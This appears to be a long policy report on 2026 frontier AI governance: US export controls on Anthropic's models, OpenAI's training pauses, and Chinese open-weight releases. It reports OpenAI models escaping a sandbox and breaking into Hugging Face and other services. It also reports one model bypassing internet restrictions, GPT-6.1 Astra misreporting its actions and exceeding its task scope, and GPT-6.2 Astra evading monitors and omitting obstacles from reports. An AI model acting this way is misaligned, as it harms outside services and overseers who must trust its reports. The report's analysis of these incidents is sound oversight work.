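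The lawyers thought the order was new in two other ways. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, though an earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered models' weights. The department had also used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown nonetheless thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

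If the department has read the law correctly, it could do the same to any American company whose AI model has foreign users. The June 2 order states that it creates no licence, but this offers little protection because the department relied on older laws.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the government kept blocking it for four more days, even though it was the version with more safeguards. That makes sense if officials cared most about knowing who the users were.

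Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did consider the earlier safeguards that strong, the technical case for the original order looks weaker.

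Anthropic also made promises to the government. It would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign staff and computing power to help test them. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, based on four questions:

- How much does it let an attacker do that existing tools do not?
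- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone discover it?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first question. A shared scale could therefore prevent some disputes like this one, though the government would not have to follow it.

The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The new filter, the promises and the extra time for the government's own defences all came in the same period, so outsiders can't tell which persuaded officials to lift the controls.

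### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

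On June 26, the day Lutnick exempted Mythos 5's users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it had not expected the group to be so small or each customer to need government approval.

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It still accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks, while the government worked out a repeatable process.

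OpenAI's own tests gave some support to both sides. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while generating about a third as many tokens. When OpenAI tested Sol on the software underlying Chrome and Firefox, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below Critical for cybersecurity. The company still called a phased release reasonable, because tests cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools. It used the preview to check whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

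CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a general release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI made the models generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

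The official's statement accurately describes the June 2 order. However, OpenAI's decision was only partly voluntary. It came two weeks after the government had effectively shut down a competitor's best models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could lead to a similar letter.

### Gold Eagle and the access lists

The June 2 order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The government launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) described it as a way for open-source groups and companies that run critical infrastructure to receive reports of flaws and fix them faster. Project Glasswing had shown the need for this, since its partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them.

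Three days later, CNBC reported that the administration was exerting much broader control, in an article ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two anonymous sources said officials now dictated which companies could use the newest models, and one said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them. CNBC thought this left the future of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt. The White House again answered that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

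The general claim was accurate for June, when officials approved the users of both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* treats the contrast between those cases and the official denial as the main story. The claim about Gold Eagle is much weaker, because it came from one unnamed person and the clearinghouse's duties under the order concern flaws and patches. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) also notes that the launch did not affect the separate scheme for access before release. That scheme lets officials help choose trusted partners, but only when a developer opts in.

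Both companies' vetted programmes were still running in November, which is also evidence against the stronger reading. But officials may influence the lists in private, and outsiders could judge this better if the government published its rules.

### The process since August

According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed selected companies on August 4, but did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Semafor observed that companies that received no briefing would have to decide whether to join without having seen the framework.

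Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, a developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

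The limits on employees' use of a model could matter as much as the delay to customers. A review that also restricts internal use slows the developer's research on its next model. The developer then has a stronger reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme or to argue that its model is not covered.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a check before release matters more for these models than for any others. An American developer could in principle avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, though it would lose much of its income from the model. The exclusion also covers most of the strongest Chinese models, which the US government could not have reviewed before release anyway.

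CAISI, which did the testing in June and July, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing some of its safety findings. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others hope that a closer connection to the president will bring it more money and influence.

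In November federal policy still rested on the voluntary order, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, although the White House Accord of September had added safety audits and a bill in Congress would make review compulsory. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, must recommend what the federal government's role should be. Trump announced the task force on October 4, and it has 120 days to report, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which makes its report due around the start of February 2027.

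### Whether a common gate would make developers safer

The case for requiring government review before release follows from the race models. In Gan's model, most of the loss from delaying alone comes from the improvement in rivals' chances of winning. If every developer had to wait equally long, their order would stay the same and this part of the loss would disappear. The comparison is imperfect, because Gan's model concerns the speed of research and a review mainly delays sales. Still, a developer that wants more time for testing should find it easier to take if its competitors must wait too.

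The summer's two cases only partly met that condition. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales after launching Fable 5, while OpenAI waited 13 days and kept GPT-5.5 on sale throughout. OpenAI's delay put it at little disadvantage for at least the first few days of its preview, since the public could not buy Fable 5 either. Axios saw OpenAI's treatment as a sign that the government was no longer singling out Anthropic. A common practice did seem to be forming, but through private negotiations over individual models.

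Anthropic supports a different and stronger form of government control, in which the government could block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process grounded in law and technical facts. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), it argued that its own treatment met none of those standards. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic added that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No safeguard resists every attack, so this objection is sound unless the government sets a severity threshold for recalls.

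Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the June letter came from hostility to Anthropic or from extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. The later request to OpenAI makes pure hostility less likely. Anthropic probably received an order rather than a request partly because it had refused to pause voluntarily.

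The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release. Governments need developers to be frank about what their models can do, but developers may give fewer warnings if they expect those warnings to be used to justify a ban. A published threshold based on independent tests would reduce this problem, because a developer could not avoid review by keeping quiet.

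Government control of access can also favour some companies unintentionally. The 20 or so businesses in the GPT-5.6 preview got the model almost two weeks before their competitors. A large developer can send engineers to Washington to answer officials' questions, which a smaller one may not be able to afford. Companies that received no briefing in August knew less about the rules than those that did.

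Sacks made the argument about foreign rivals in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. The timing supports his argument less than it seems to. Moonshot announced K3 only eight days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, and it could not have built the model in the two or three weeks that sales of American models were delayed. A longer review would matter more, especially if it also kept developers from using their own models.

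The restrictions could also help foreign rivals more slowly. Marcus thought the June letter would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China and make investors question whether American AI companies were a safe investment. Ball found it absurd to block Britons from American models while approving exports of advanced chips to China. A foreign business that suddenly lost access to Fable 5 has a reason to keep an alternative ready, such as an open-weight Chinese model running on its own machines, which the US government could not switch off.

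## OpenAI's slowdown over its Astra models

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training and was delaying its strongest model, Astra. No government had ordered it to, and its rivals went on building and selling their own models. Anthropic had been ahead when it withheld Mythos Preview in April, but OpenAI thought it had lost ground, and Sam Altman told TIME that in pretraining "we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026). The race models predict strong pressure on a company in that position to keep going, so OpenAI's decision to slow down is a hard test of them.

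### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the environment to contain them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains.

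OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). In August, its staff told a security conference that the agents had been working together for months beforehand, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called closely watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the work it considered riskiest.

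Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On August 7 it announced a separate problem. Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

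- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

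### What OpenAI paused and changed

OpenAI said on August 18 that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often by running code and using tools, and is rewarded for good results. The largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued so that staff could test the new safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Many other jobs involving Astra also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Work on customer products continued.

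Many of the lasting changes concerned containment. OpenAI now runs the code its models write in stricter sandboxes and does more of its risky work without internet access. A model that escapes from one sandbox should no longer be able to reach the internet or other internal networks. The company also removed shared services and standing permissions that an intruder could exploit, and it is investing in using its own models to continuously attack these defences.

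OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, meaning the computing power that the monitored models use to produce output, which is only part of the company's total computing budget. Unlike a pause, this expense will continue for as long as OpenAI trains models this way.

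These measures cover training and internal use because the Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, so delaying Astra's release would not have prevented another like it. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products had at the time and concluded that they would have stopped the break-in, so the weakness was in its research systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The Preparedness Framework also required safeguards during development.

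Pausing training also sets a company back more in a race than delaying a release does. A company can still use an unreleased model for research, but pausing training delays its later models too. Gan's model therefore applies more directly to OpenAI's pause than to Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, ten days after announcing that it was on hold, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI described the large run as work on future versions of Astra, so the run may have contributed to the models that followed.

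On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test's published security flaws during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

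OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it first announced the slowdown. A limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to TNW's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cybersecurity limits, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, whereas Sol did so 56% of the time when it ran without its product safeguards.

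It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the delay. OpenAI credits several long-running projects, some of which changed the pretraining data, and a few weeks in August cannot account for those. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere, partly because it can recognise tests. Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Although Astra behaved better, it was therefore harder to monitor, and much of OpenAI's new protection relied on monitoring.

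### A second pause

The new safeguards partly failed within weeks. On September 20 a model in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert and a person acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

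OpenAI abandoned that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, a broader pause than the one in August. It still released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days after the incident.

The pause lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on October 1, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links this decision to the series of incidents.

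OpenAI had good reason to be this strict. After July it had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. When it set its own AI agents to attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

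OpenAI also built an emergency stop called Control Room. A model must check with this system before producing output, so staff can stop a job even if the model doesn't follow an instruction to stop. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the job stops at most 35 seconds after staff give the instruction. The system stops a model only after somebody decides to intervene, and part of the problem in September was that staff were unsure about that decision.

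### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On September 28, with training still paused, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its authorised tasks and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

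The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes that it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also make the agent more likely to exceed its limits when permitted methods fail. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the report did not identify.

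OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. The next day, in its statement on managing risk, it cited both the training pauses and the decision about GPT-6.1 as examples of its approach. It said its requirements slow releases but let it proceed with more confidence. One requirement is stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, presented as a "safety case", a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits that it cannot yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

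GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. It performed about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some of them. It was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because stronger models pose harder problems and tests become less reliable.

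### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

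The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true, because company policy may protect the information an outside evaluator most needs. To judge between them, outsiders would need to know what the three shared with METR and what the policies allowed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers flagged bad behaviour in tests. Even if the company is right about the policies, researchers who fear for their jobs may be less willing to raise such problems.

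In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups that give outside evaluators a formal way to get information. Former OpenAI safety researchers considered the terms unacceptable, according to thezvi.

### What the delays cost

Competitors released several models while OpenAI was dealing with these problems. Of the releases in the table below, Bloomberg reported Alibaba's and The Next Web reported Moonshot's.

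| 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| October | GPT-6.1 Astra planned but shelved | Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max |

Google had also developed Gemini 4 Argon by October, according to Decrypt.

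Despite the August delay, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with a score of 169 until Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's 5-point lead equaled about four months of progress. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI found that the two were roughly tied. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2.

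Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more. If OpenAI had launched it in October, it would have come out two to seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI might have stayed ahead when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. OpenAI's revenue still grew quickly in the third quarter, which included the August pause and most of the September one, but that growth doesn't show what the company would have earned without the delays.

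The direct expense was small for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at most 0.15% of one quarter's revenue. OpenAI has published no figure for the delays to its research, which it described as a "great cost". In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for common industry standards, saying that the September pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Wanting those standards gives them a reason to emphasize the disadvantage, even if it was real.

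### Why OpenAI slowed down

One explanation is that a few weeks' delay is less frightening to a company near the top that expects to regain the lead afterwards. OpenAI had fallen behind its own plans, but it knew that it had a very strong model almost ready. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that Altman told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters". OpenAI also said that Astra had already met the company's goal of automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

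Yet Anthropic was also near the top and decided not to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A strong position may make restraint possible, but it does not explain why OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not.

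The Hugging Face incident explains much of the difference. OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, its spokesperson said everything had been paused after the incident, and the company dates the two-week training pause from the incident in its own account. Anthropic also had security incidents, but its models had gained internet access through a mistake in the test setup, not by escaping from a sandbox, so it could more easily argue that its containment worked.

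OpenAI was under pressure from Congress and from staff departures. Members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). Several senior people responsible for safety and ethics had recently left the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused, but he still considered the pause a sincere effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

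OpenAI's own policy also seems to have prolonged the slowdown, which began with an accident. Forlini notes that its framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not use the framework's clause about rivals to lower that requirement, though it also decided when the safeguards were adequate.

External pressure explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any customer had used the model. But it also had a business reason, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work. Askell and colleagues argued that markets reward safety where buyers can judge it, and buyers would soon have noticed these faults. The decision is better evidence that OpenAI will withhold a flawed product than that it will give up a profitable one to prevent a rare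 catastrophe.

Sceptics can also point out that the delays were short. The two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total, and some of the company's work continued during both. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed" in September, the month of the second pause. In Gan's model, a large risk remains even if every developer delays by a year.

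Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, replies that the right measure is whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not whether they delay for a fixed period. By that measure, a short pause can be better than a long one if it fixes a real weakness. The August pause partly failed, since a model got around its restrictions again in September. OpenAI's response was more thorough that time, with no internet access during training and a way to stop a run within seconds. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* gave a similar warning in August, citing Anthropic's retreat from its own promise to pause.

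Gan's model predicts that restraint by one developer achieves little, and at first OpenAI's rivals did not follow its lead. On November 30, however, Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining and an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve that model's successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would give the company more time to work on security and alignment. He did not attribute the delay to OpenAI's example, and by then Anthropic also had METR's findings to consider.

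## Moonshot's Kimi models and open-weight release in China

Moonshot published the weights of two of the strongest models of 2026, Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. It cannot correct or withdraw the copies that others have downloaded, so any precaution meant to cover those copies had to come before publication. OpenAI could pause Astra's training and shelve GPT-6.1 because it had kept both models' weights.

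### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 through its own apps and API, and promised to release the weights by July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, the DeepSeek model that drew worldwide attention to Chinese open weights in January 2025. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Within a day, K3 had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for front-end coding, or building the part of a website or app that users see (The Wire China, 2026).

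K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes this as close to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot did not offer K3 as a cheap substitute for American models, as DeepSeek had with R1.

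On July 23, four days before the weights were due, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview. K3 got through 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one attempt in ten. On ExploitBench, K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 on average.

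AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This gave Moonshot a reason to delay the release, but the finding that K3 was well behind the strongest models was a reason to go ahead. Moonshot published the weights as promised, though under a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes.

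### K3.1 Pro and the 12 days before its weights

Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23, for a third less than K3, and published the weights on November 4. The new model is the same size as K3. Moonshot made it by giving K3 a large additional round of reinforcement learning and changing some of the layers that handle long inputs, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model works through typed commands, just below Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and above GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). It ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' tasks turn out.

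Zhipu released a comparable model, GLM-5.3, between the two Kimi models. In all three cases, the developer published the weights shortly after it began selling the model.

| Model | On sale | Weights public | Safety work before the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | By July 27 | AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | August 28 | Zhipu tested and strengthened safeguards, with selected security partners |
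| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | Moonshot had removed hacking material from training |

Moonshot could have used the 12 days between K3.1 Pro's launch and the release of its weights as one step of a staged release. Customers were using the model on Moonshot's own servers, and the company could still have changed it or withheld the weights. But Moonshot had set the deadline at launch, before it could learn anything from those customers, and it had already kept to K3's date after AISI and CAISI reported on the safeguards. So although the release happened in stages, there is little sign that anything found during the gap would have changed the outcome. The gap also helped Moonshot commercially, because nobody else could sell access to the model until the weights were out.

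Zhipu used the delay before releasing its weights more deliberately. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the controls. The company said it was doing so because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

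Two weeks is also very little time for defenders. Under Commey's formula, with his baseline for how soon attackers find a substitute, a defender who needs two weeks on average has a 62% chance of finishing within a two-week head start, and one who needs three months has a 14% chance. Even these figures apply only if defenders alone have the model during the head start, and both companies were already selling access.

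### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot found material about hacking in the text it used for K3.1 Pro's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning, and in the simulated tasks it used for reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both and kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

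This kind of precaution matters more for an open-weight model than for a proprietary one. Classifiers like Fable 5's don't apply when somebody runs a model on their own machines, and further training can remove a model's habit of refusing. But teaching a model a skill it never learned takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. The developer also can't go back and fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

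Moonshot measured the effect of filtering by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unfiltered version scored 90.5% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. Filtering doubled the share of problems the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the predecessor scored 33%, according to The Next Web, so the score would have risen by 57.5 points without filtering, and filtering prevented only about a sixth of that rise.

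Scores on other tests also rose sharply. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2% and K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%. Zhipu lists a score of 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that the US government had allowed only about 20 companies to use in late June. Different companies reported these scores, so small differences mean little. Still, an open-weight model with its hacking material removed had come close to a model that officials had restricted four months earlier. K3.1 Pro was further behind the newest proprietary models on ExploitGym, where it scored 20.7%, compared with 34.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

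Filtering probably removed so little for two reasons. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and persistence, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Further training can quickly increase a model's exploit skills. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, and the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Somebody with enough computing power could try the same with K3.1 Pro's public weights to restore the skills that Moonshot removed.

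Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This modest standard permits more capable weights whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. OpenAI similarly judges its safeguards against the risk from other companies' products. Moonshot also compares K3.1 Pro with the best proprietary models, whose full hacking ability is available only to vetted users. An open-weight model can be less capable at hacking than those models and still give everyone abilities they could not get before.

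Without the filtering, Moonshot's model would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, but the published version did not. Few customers choose a model for its ability to write exploits, though, and the published version kept the programming skills they pay for. Moonshot announced the filtering about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. It must have done the work before then, but it may have expected the rules.

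### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve them. US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier this year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026). Once a model's weights are public, other companies can run it on their own chips. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights makes use of computing capacity "that other people have invested in". He thinks the chip controls make releasing weights openly more attractive but do not fully explain the strategy.

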